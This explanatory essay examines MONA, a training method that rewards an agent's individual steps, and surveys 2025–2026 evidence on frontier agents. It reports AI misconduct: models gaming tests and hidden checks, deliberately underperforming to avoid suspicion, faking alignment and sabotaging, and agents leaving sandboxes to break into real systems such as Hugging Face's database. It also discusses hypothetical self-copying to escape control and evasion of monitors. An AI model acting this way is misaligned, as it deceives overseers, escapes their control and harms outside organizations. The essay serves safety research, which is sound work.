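An agent that does open-ended work on a computer, such as answering email, editing files and filling in web forms, often learns what to do next only when a page loads or a program reports an error, whereas a person who reviews studies knows the stages of the work in advance. To train such an agent with step-wise approval, an overseer has to judge a huge number of small actions in changing situations. Farquhar and colleagues never trained one, but readers of their blog post asked how it would work, and Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, answered some of their questions.

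### A debate over every action

In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader called Daniel sketched a possible training run. The agent takes a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each. For each action, one model argues that it is good, another argues that it is bad, and a third judges the debate, all without seeing what the action leads to. The judge's verdict is the agent's reward. The three models use about 10,000 tokens per action in total, so evaluation takes about ten quadrillion tokens, a thousand times the ten trillion the agent uses to act.

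Daniel worried that the agent would learn to please the judges instead of getting the work done. One possible answer, which Daniel also raised, is to use copies of the agent as judges and give them more time to think, so that the judging improves along with the agent.

Another commenter had arrived at a similar design that kept a person involved. The person sees a problem, the intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. Two models debate the steps until the person can choose one. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant one may contain a hidden message. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, the debaters learn to convince the judge, and the judge's scores train the model that gives approval.

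This commenter would tell the person to prefer several steps that each make sense to one large step that nobody can follow, even if that step is correct. The design therefore deliberately gives up some performance. It also depends on the debaters not colluding, which is harder to ensure if they are copies of the agent.

The commenter guessed that such feedback would hold up for agents below superhuman ability that reason for less than a million tokens. The commenter argued that people are still easier to fool about the result of a task that took weeks than about a single step. That is plausible for a large software project, where faults can be anywhere, but the shopping assistant's customers were easier to fool during the conversation than after the purchase.

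### A wrong click and the one after it

Shah expected ordinary mistakes from an agent of the modest ability Daniel had in mind, and saw little reason to think it would outwit its judges. Suppose the agent has to book a restaurant table but clicks on the menu, and an inattentive overseer approves. The overseer can see the task's history, so at the next step it should approve of going back, and then of clicking on the booking link. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. Shah took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

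The inefficiency could be small. In a hypothetical booking that needs 40 useful clicks, if 5% of attempts at a useful click go wrong and each wrong click takes one more to undo, the agent needs about 44 clicks on average. But this assumes that mistakes are random and reversible. If a page's layout misleads the overseer every time, the agent learns to click the wrong link every time, and going back only returns it to the same page. The agent may also be unable to undo a click that pays a deposit.

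To prevent simple errors, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. An overseer who sees that a click opened the menu will not mistake it for progress with the booking. This recommendation is looser than the rule in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, which says that approval should not depend on directly observing an action's consequences. The difference is small if the overseer sees only the next page. A MONA agent can already gain by influencing the state that its action immediately produces, and showing that state to the overseer does not make any later state count towards the reward. However, the agent can then gain from a misleading result, such as a page that shows a success message when no booking exists.

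Shah also thought that a debate was unnecessary at this level, and that an ordinary human overseer or perhaps a language model would be enough.

### Booking a table at two step sizes

Shah's other advice was to make the steps larger. If each action is only a button click, one step could include perhaps 100 actions. With 10,000 tokens per judgement, judging would then take ten times as many tokens as acting, instead of a thousand times as many.

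A hundred clicks don't automatically count as one step, however, because the agent could react to each page that loads. The developer could have the agent write all the clicks in advance as a script, so that it sees nothing until the script ends, but the script fails as soon as a page looks different from what the agent expected. Alternatively, the developer could let the agent react to each page and give a single reward for the whole batch of clicks. This lengthens the optimization horizon to cover the batch, so training can reinforce a hack that fits inside it.

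Suppose a user wants a table for four on Friday at a restaurant that takes no deposit. The booking takes 40 clicks and form entries, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when a confirmation arrives. If the agent keeps the "no deposit" filter on, it gets a confirmation 60% of the time. Removing the filter early on lets it find more restaurants and raises that rate to 90%, but the user may have to pay a deposit.

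| | Each click or entry is a step | The whole booking is a step |
|---|---|---|
| **What the overseer judges** | Whether one click is useful | Whether the agent handled the booking well |
| **Tokens spent on judging** | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| **What the confirmation reinforces** | The last click | All 40 actions |
| **Extra reward for removing the filter, if the overseer notices nothing** | 0 | 0.3 |

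If the whole booking is one step, MONA offers no protection against this hack, because the reward for the confirmation reinforces everything the agent did to get it. If each click is a step, the agent gets no reward from the confirmation for removing the filter. The overseer may still approve the removal, since an empty list of results looks like a good reason to relax a filter, but then the agent's reward comes only from the overseer's mistake.

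A developer could also divide the booking into four stages: making a shortlist, checking the restaurants, filling in the form and submitting it. At 10,000 tokens per judgement, this takes 40,000 tokens. The agent removes the filter in the first stage and receives the confirmation in the last, so the confirmation still does not reinforce the removal. A shortlist is also easier to judge than a click, because the overseer can compare it with the user's request.

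### How large a step can be

Farquhar and colleagues note that most environments have a natural step size, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a web server, which a developer can use as a starting point. A step should be small enough to judge and safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. This may still allow long steps for a weak agent, but an agent far more capable than people might need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

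The number of words or clicks in a step is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A command of a few characters can delete a folder, while a 2,000-word draft does nothing until somebody sends it. It therefore makes sense to end a step just before an action the agent cannot undo, so that the overseer judges the preparations separately from the action. This does not help if the action is a single click that transfers money, because that click cannot be divided into smaller steps. Approval is also only a training signal and does not stop the agent from carrying out a step that gets a low rating. For irreversible actions, the developer still needs a simulation, a spending limit or a person who must give permission.

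Very small steps have a different problem, because the overseer can hardly tell good ones from bad ones. In the grid-world example, where approval was noisy, the better of two nearly equal moves got the higher rating only about 52% of the time. If two larger steps differ in value by 0.5 and the errors keep the same standard deviation of 0.3, the better one gets the higher rating about 88% of the time. In practice the errors also grow with step size, because the overseer has more to check. A step is too large once the errors grow faster than the difference in value.

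Small steps can also work against each other. One commenter compared a MONA agent to an economic model in which each generation pursues its own interests and may undo the previous generation's work. For example, if the overseer's preference changed between steps, an agent might sort a user's files by date and then re-sort them by project. One reply was that the overseer's long-term plan should prevent most such conflicts, but that a bad enough overseer could cause them. It would probably help if the overseer kept a written plan for the whole task, or if the agent took fewer, larger steps.

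### Whether the overseer could do the work itself

An overseer that knows which click is best could make the click itself. A reader suggested this for simple tasks such as restaurant bookings, with a frozen model choosing each action, observing the result and undoing the action if it looked wrong. Shah replied in early 2025 that if asking a language model to choose actions were enough, somebody would have released such a product long before. Agents have since become much better at using computers. Where a model can already do a task well, there is little reason to train another one on its approval, except to save money. In Daniel's sketch, a debate takes 10,000 tokens per action, while the trained agent uses about ten.

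MONA is more interesting when the agent can find better steps than the overseer would think of. The same reader saw three possible results of training: the agent might learn to do whatever the overseer would have done, to take steps that look impressive but achieve nothing, or to find useful steps that the overseer would have missed.

One of the researchers replied that their coding and loan experiments pointed to useful new behaviour, because true performance improved during MONA training. The starting score is what the model achieves without training, so an identical model choosing the actions would presumably have scored no higher than that. But the agents also learned from whether their code passed the tests and whether their loan decisions were right. In the coding task, the agent also had instructions to program badly, and its judge did not. The improvement therefore doesn't measure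 how much an agent gains from approval alone. Measuring that would require running the reader's comparison, with the overseer allowed to observe results and undo its own mistakes.

Another reader proposed that a weaker, trusted model should make the decisions while a stronger model gives advice and earns a reward when the weaker one approves of it. Replies pointed out that if developers train the weaker model on results, it learns to accept whatever advice leads to a high score and no longer restrains the stronger model. If they leave it untrained, the arrangement is close to ordinary MONA, because the stronger model learns to give advice that the weaker one accepts without changes.

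### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that training on predicted consequences makes reinforcement learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. One of his examples applies directly to a computer-using agent. The agent sends an email, and nobody yet knows whether it was a good one. Under outcome-based training, the overseer can withhold reward until the reply arrives, and a good reply then reinforces the email automatically. Under step-wise approval, the overseer has to predict the reply, and may need to understand the task better than the agent does.

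Ngo also showed that, in theory, approval and reward are interchangeable. Let *M(s,a)* be the approval for action *a* in state *s*. If the action leads to state *s′*, define the reward as

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a'),$$

where the maximum is the highest approval available for any action *a′* in the next state and *γ* is the discount factor. Outcome-based training on *R* then has the same best policy as step-wise training on *M*. Suppose opening a booking page gets an approval of 0.8, and the best action on that page gets 0.9 and ends the task. Without discounting, opening the page earns −0.1 and the next action earns 0.9, which adds up to the original 0.8. An agent trained on either signal benefits from planning, since it has to work out which actions have high value. So a short horizon does not by itself make the best behaviour safe.

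Shah replied that the conversion undoes useful work. Approval already measures how good each action is, whereas an agent trained on *R* has to learn this again from later rewards. More importantly, the formula does not show which kind of feedback people are likely to get right. Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points, which a person judging each move would not have approved of.

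A person who saw the boat going in circles could also have corrected the reward, so the disagreement depended on how people judge actions. Ngo thought that for a highly capable agent, approval would have to come from predicting an action's results and rating them, which carries the same risks as rewarding the results. Shah thought that people judge most actions by habits and rules of thumb, and that with help from other models, an overseer could be more capable than the agent it trains. Shah's account fits a restaurant booking, where anybody can see that a deposit breaks the user's condition, but Ngo's fits a long engineering project better, since no rule of thumb can show whether an unusual design will work.

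Ngo doubted that short-sighted training prevents manipulation, either. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the following ones. The propaganda in its own prediction influences it, so it rates the first paragraph more highly. An overseer that predicts the agent's work only in outline avoids this, but Ngo argued that it could not train a highly capable agent. An overseer of a simulated rocket project, for instance, has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

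The dilemma is strongest for an overseer that has to foresee everything. An overseer of a rocket project could instead approve a design first and later approve the bolts that the design requires. The overseer then has to look only a short way ahead for each judgement, but the agent cannot learn designs whose advantages appear only in the details.

In the same discussion, Shah suggested that the overseer could watch a whole run before approving its individual actions. Ngo answered that if the early actions led the overseer to misjudge the result, the overseer would approve them all, and the incentive for multi-step manipulation would return. The MONA paper later ruled out approving actions in this way.

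### Long-term goals that training never rewarded

Shah agreed with Ngo that training on single steps need not produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had analyzed the method a couple of years before the MONA paper and explained how long-term goals could arise. An agent that wants high approval has to predict what the overseer will think, and the overseer thinks about the future. The agent therefore tends to get approval when it expects a project to succeed, and it may come to want the success itself.

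A computer-using agent that cares whether its software project succeeds will usually propose steps that the overseer likes, so training reinforces that concern. Its concern for the project conflicts with the overseer's approval only in unusual situations, such as when the agent could secure the project by copying itself to a server where nobody can stop it. The overseer would rate that step very poorly, but if it cannot be reversed, the low rating comes too late to correct the agent.

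Small steps do not necessarily prevent such planning. In the version Byrnes examined, a single step could consist of an agent thinking privately for five hours and then proposing one email. Limiting the thinking time would make a secret plan less likely, but he doubted that an agent with this limit could do much useful work. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a single step could serve such a plan, but do not think it necessarily would.

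### Byrnes's doubts about performance

Byrnes accepted that step-wise approval removes the reward for gaining power in the real world over several steps. He mainly doubted whether an agent trained this way could compete with others. He thought the loss of performance might be zero or even negative for the AI systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out for themselves, but very large for systems capable enough to transform the economy.

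He asked readers to imagine an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that only the boss's opinion of that email will matter. A real employee, even one who does not care about the company, knows that a careless email may cause trouble next week. A MONA agent has learned to consider such trouble only to the extent that its overseer foresees it.

Step-wise approval therefore depends heavily on how well the overseer knows the project. In Byrnes's example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the overseer has to understand the design so far and some metallurgy to see why. Without that knowledge, the overseer can't distinguish it from thousands of other questions that sound just as reasonable.

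If one of 1,000 similar questions would help, and the overseer mistakenly rates 1% of the others just as highly, about ten useless questions get the same approval as the useful one, so training doesn't teach the agent to prefer it. To tell them apart, the overseer might have to repeat much of the agent's work, and judging would then take about as much work as the project itself.

Questions and small experiments are especially vulnerable, because their value lies in what the agent does not yet know. An agent fixing a software fault may open an obscure log file to test a hunch. If the hunch is right, outcome-based training rewards the fix, which reinforces opening the file. Under MONA, the agent has to show the overseer beforehand why it should open the file. Byrnes expected such explanations to become gradually more elaborate and then misleading wherever the overseer cannot check them. He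 also expected the agent to lose good moves that people cannot understand, like AlphaGo's move 37.

These objections to MONA are strong for long projects where the overseer checks in only occasionally, but weaker when the overseer follows the whole project and can consult the same files as the agent. A language model that already knows some engineering would also ask mostly sensible questions, rather than choosing among the 1,000 at random, just as the agents in the coding and loan experiments kept good habits that the approval did not reward. But habits from earlier training cannot take the agent far beyond what it could already do, which is where outcome-based training has its greatest advantage.

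### What a test on realistic agents would need

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of MONA on a realistic web, desktop or software agent. Farquhar and colleagues tried more realistic settings early in their project, but found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, even without MONA. By January 2025 they thought this had probably become easier, but the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work.

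The software and workplace experiments described earlier, *ExecCritic* and Shen's study, do not supply the missing evidence because neither compared outcome rewards with judgements that reinforced only the step being judged. In both, later rewards could still reinforce earlier steps.

A useful experiment would train three agents on the same tasks. The first would learn from the final result alone. The second would also receive a judge's score for each step, and its training would credit each step with all later rewards. The third would receive the same scores and results, but each would reinforce only the step where it was received. Comparing the first two would show what step-level feedback adds, and comparing the last two would show what MONA gains and loses by cutting off later rewards. For 1,000 bookings of 40 clicks each, debating every click would take 400 million tokens, while judging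 four stages per booking would take 40 million.

The experiment would also need a measure of true performance beyond the training score. In February 2025, one of the MONA researchers gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. When the programs later fail, users assume that nobody could have anticipated the failure. Developers could detect this problem by training a second agent with MONA and comparing how often each agent's code fails in use.

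The same researcher said that running MONA was about as hard as running ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the biggest open question was how to provide approval that makes the agent perform well. In Heath's later attempt in the grid world, the agent with learned approval rarely did its job, which suggests that providing good approval is difficult even in an environment with two boxes and a camera. On a computer, the overseer would also have to recognize a useful email, search or command in the middle of a project it may only partly understand.

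## Frontier agents in 2025 and 2026: whether current systems can do without it

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the agents of that time. They thought developers could probably detect reward hacking and patch it before it caused catastrophic harm. They also thought the agents were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the likely loss of performance. In the discussion of the blog post, Shah added that there was not much serious reward hacking, let alone over several steps.

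Whether the advice still holds therefore depends on whether developers can detect hacks, whether they can fix them before serious harm occurs, and whether the stakes are limited. The paper predicted that the answers would change as agents moved into more complex environments with vague criteria for success. Developers would no longer be able to trust their ratings of the agents, partly because the agents' own actions could distort those ratings.

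### More hacking, some of it over several steps

Shah's remark soon looked out of date. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking in its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the hacking to misalignment, because the models knew that users did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. Clearer instructions are therefore unlikely to fix the problem completely.

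The same report describes how METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. An outcome score based on those tests would have rewarded a lot of work that the projects could not use. MONA's first condition, an imperfect outcome score, therefore holds for at least some ordinary software work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent cases. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The model used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic documented a case in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse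 solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Both are multi-step hacks. A submission that only reveals hidden tests doesn't raise the score until a later submission uses the information. If a training task allowed this, outcome-based training would credit the final score to the submission that exposed the tests. MONA would reward that submission only if the overseer thought it helped with the task.

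Other current hacks take a single step. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", that explains a set of examples. After training on automatically checked answers, models stopped looking for rules and instead listed each example's label, which the checker accepted. MONA would reinforce such an answer just as outcome-based training does. Testing the proposed rule on new examples would expose the hack.

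### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

A hack in a training exercise may be harmless in itself, but it can change how the model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment*, November 2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to hack the reward. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, although the training had targeted none of this.

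The researchers then applied ordinary chat-based safety training. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had worked.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a partial reproduction of the effect in open models, including a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo. The effect is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models or training environments, though its strength varied with how the models learned about the hacks.

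This research changes how a developer should estimate the harm from a missed hack. In the coding experiment with the "bad programmer" prompt, the worst direct result was useless code for short exercises. If learning to cheat on such exercises makes a model more willing to sabotage other work, the harm is much larger. MONA could help by keeping training from reinforcing multi-step hacks, but a model might generalize the same way from single-step hacks, which MONA does not prevent.

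### Whether models learn to please the grader

An agent can earn high rewards by trying to do what its developers intend or by trying to satisfy its grader, which may be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

The two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers had to bring them into conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. Describing only the grader would have made the results ambiguous, because a model trying to help its users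 might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
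|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so the difference arose because the belief that honesty would earn reward made it honest, not because the documents made it dishonest. A similar difference appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

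The team also tested harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional European law. When the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during training. The trend therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general readiness to act on new beliefs.

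Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. In a test of one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

The main evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. A test by vigji did not find the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. This is a reason to doubt that all such training produces reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and procedure many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a negative result in a new model could reflect a poorly adjusted set-up.

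*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* suggests that reinforcement learning did affect how Olmo responds to being assessed. It compares two versions of the model, identical except that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version said about twice as often that it might be in a test. This does not contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without wanting to please the grader.

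### Varied training and general strategies

Training a model on a wider range of tasks may not teach it to do what developers want instead of exploiting scoring programs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

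Suppose a developer can run a million training episodes. With ten environments, each gets 100,000 episodes, which is enough to strengthen a habit that works only there. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 100, so a habit specific to one environment gets little practice, while working out what the grader rewards can increase reward in all million episodes.

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. But the model compares reward-seeking with behaviour that earns reward without any thought of reward. A sincere wish to do what the developers intend could also work across environments, as long as the rewards match those intentions.

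Step-wise approval would not obviously prevent reward-seeking, because trying to please the overseer who approves its steps would work for a MONA agent in every environment. But the two methods can reward different actions. In the promise task, outcome-based training could reward the agent's use of the forbidden tool if it finished the program. Under MONA, an overseer who remembered the promise could give that step a low rating, and the later success would not make up for it. Even so, an agent that behaved well only for the rating might still break its promises when it thought nobody was rating it.

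### Detecting hacks in 2026

In 2025, reading a model's written reasoning was an effective way to detect hacks. METR used simple monitors of this kind to find cheating in its own evaluations. It also gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used it. A monitor also caught many cases of cheating by GPT-5.

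This method works less well if the model does not write down the relevant thought. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's text mentioned grading. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

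Detection can be hard even when the behaviour leaves a clear record, as a series of accidents in cybersecurity tests shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found that one in August while preparing material for METR.

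Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring about this type of incident, because internet access leaves traces that a program can look for. There is no comparable sign that a test is too easy or that a report leaves out an inconvenient result.

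So developers can still detect many hacks, including some elaborate ones, but often only after they happen. The answer to the first test is weaker than it was in January 2025.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that prompted Baum's analysis of training incentives. According to *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to get a high score in an internal safety test. It left the isolated test environment, entered Hugging Face's production database and carried out more than 17,000 operations there, all without anyone noticing at the time.

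The test scored success at the assigned task, and no safeguard stopped the agent when it went outside the test to succeed. The agent broke into the systems of a real company that had no part in the exercise. In reward-hacking terms, the observed score counted the result but not whether the agent was allowed to use the methods that produced it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case, an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, as was their normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its generally released models.

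### Whether training or the test set-up was at fault

These incidents happened during evaluations in which the model could reach outside systems. MONA only changes how training assigns rewards, so it cannot remove that access. An isolated test environment would have prevented the harm whatever the model had learned. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

The set-up was mostly to blame for the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. An outside partner had built the evaluations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. An overseer with the same false information would probably have approved of attacking what appeared to be a simulated target, so MONA would not have helped unless the overseer had known more than the agent.

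Training is a more plausible contributor when a model knows the limits of its task and crosses them anyway. Suppose an agent trains on security exercises and succeeds in 40% of attempts when it stays within the permitted network and 70% when it leaves. Outcome-based training then gives leaving an average advantage of 0.3 over staying. Under MONA, the later success adds nothing to the reward for leaving, and an overseer who knows the limits can give that step a low rating.

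If the final score checked only whether the agent submitted the right data, it would still reward the agent wherever the data came from. The developer would also have to pay for the judging. One reader assumed 10,000 tokens per judgement for a computer-using agent, and at that rate 17,000 operations would take 170 million tokens. A person who spent ten seconds on each operation would need about 47 hours.

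Nobody appears to have compared models trained with and without MONA on such tests, so we can only infer how it would have affected these incidents. Baum's argument makes it plausible that outcome-based training contributed, but the incidents do not show that it was the cause. A model could also ignore a limit because it misunderstood its instructions or assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise.

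### Fixing hacks before serious harm

The second test requires a fix to work and to come in time. The fixes for the test set-ups were straightforward, but they came after models had affected outside organizations. In the January 2026 case, Anthropic did not know about the problem for about seven months.

Fixing the model itself is less certain to work. In the Anthropic study of November 2025, ordinary safety training did not fix the agentic behaviour. Inoculation prompting can help, but Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

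They also suspect that safety training will work less well on reward-seeking models, which may learn what their graders want in a particular situation without changing what they do elsewhere. They cite earlier research in which training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The evidence is preliminary, but it casts doubt on patching, since a patched model could pass the developer's tests because it is still seeking reward, as it was when it hacked them.

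MONA does not solve this problem either, because a developer would still need to find out whether an agent behaves well only when it expects a rating. Its advantage is that it removes the reward for multi-step hacks before anyone has found them, so developers should have fewer hacks to fix.

### How high the stakes are

Farquhar and colleagues expected patching to become unreliable once models could copy themselves. METR has since studied a related danger inside AI companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the agents they used internally.

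According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, but such agents are no longer weak systems in low-stakes uses, especially when they work on the software and research of the companies that build them.

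More recent assessments still rate the risk of catastrophe as low. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had unknown misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

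In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

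The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review was not a full investigation. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because they had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

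The third test therefore still supports the 2025 advice if it concerns catastrophe, but no longer does if it concerns any serious harm to outsiders, as the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere show. By METR's explanation, this support is also temporary, because it depends on capability limits that developers are working to remove.

### What developers have adopted

No developer appears to have reported training a released agent with MONA, or with any other method that rewards each step only on a judgement made without seeing later results. Rating single chatbot answers is similar, but developers use it mainly for short exchanges. Google DeepMind described MONA again in its April 2025 approach to AGI safety, and does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or updated its advice about current systems.

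This lack of adoption is weak evidence about whether the method works. A reader of the blog post asked why companies were not already using it if it made agents capable. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but did not believe that AI laboratories were competent enough to have already adopted every idea that served their goals. Companies that compete on test scores also have a reason to avoid MONA, because it earns lower observed reward.

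Companies also do not publish all their training methods. A company could use step-wise approval for part of an agent's training without saying so, and outside researchers would have trouble recognizing it from the finished model.

### Keeping the 2025 advice or revising it

The best reason to keep the advice is that developers have more reliable remedies for the failures they have seen. Isolated test environments and correct configurations would have prevented the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Better checkers can catch many single-step hacks, which MONA would not reduce. A developer who switched now would probably lose performance in exchange for a benefit that nobody appears to have measured outside small experiments.

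The original reasons for the advice that current systems can do without MONA have weakened. Multi-step hacks now occur in frontier models, and at least one model tried to disguise what it had done. Developers have found serious incidents months late, and some repairs work only in the situations where somebody tests them. METR still considers the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models are not capable enough, which is little evidence that developers could detect or repair a dangerous hack in a stronger model. If developers wait until models are that capable before trying MONA on realistic agents, they will have to learn how to choose step sizes and provide good approval when mistakes do the most harm.
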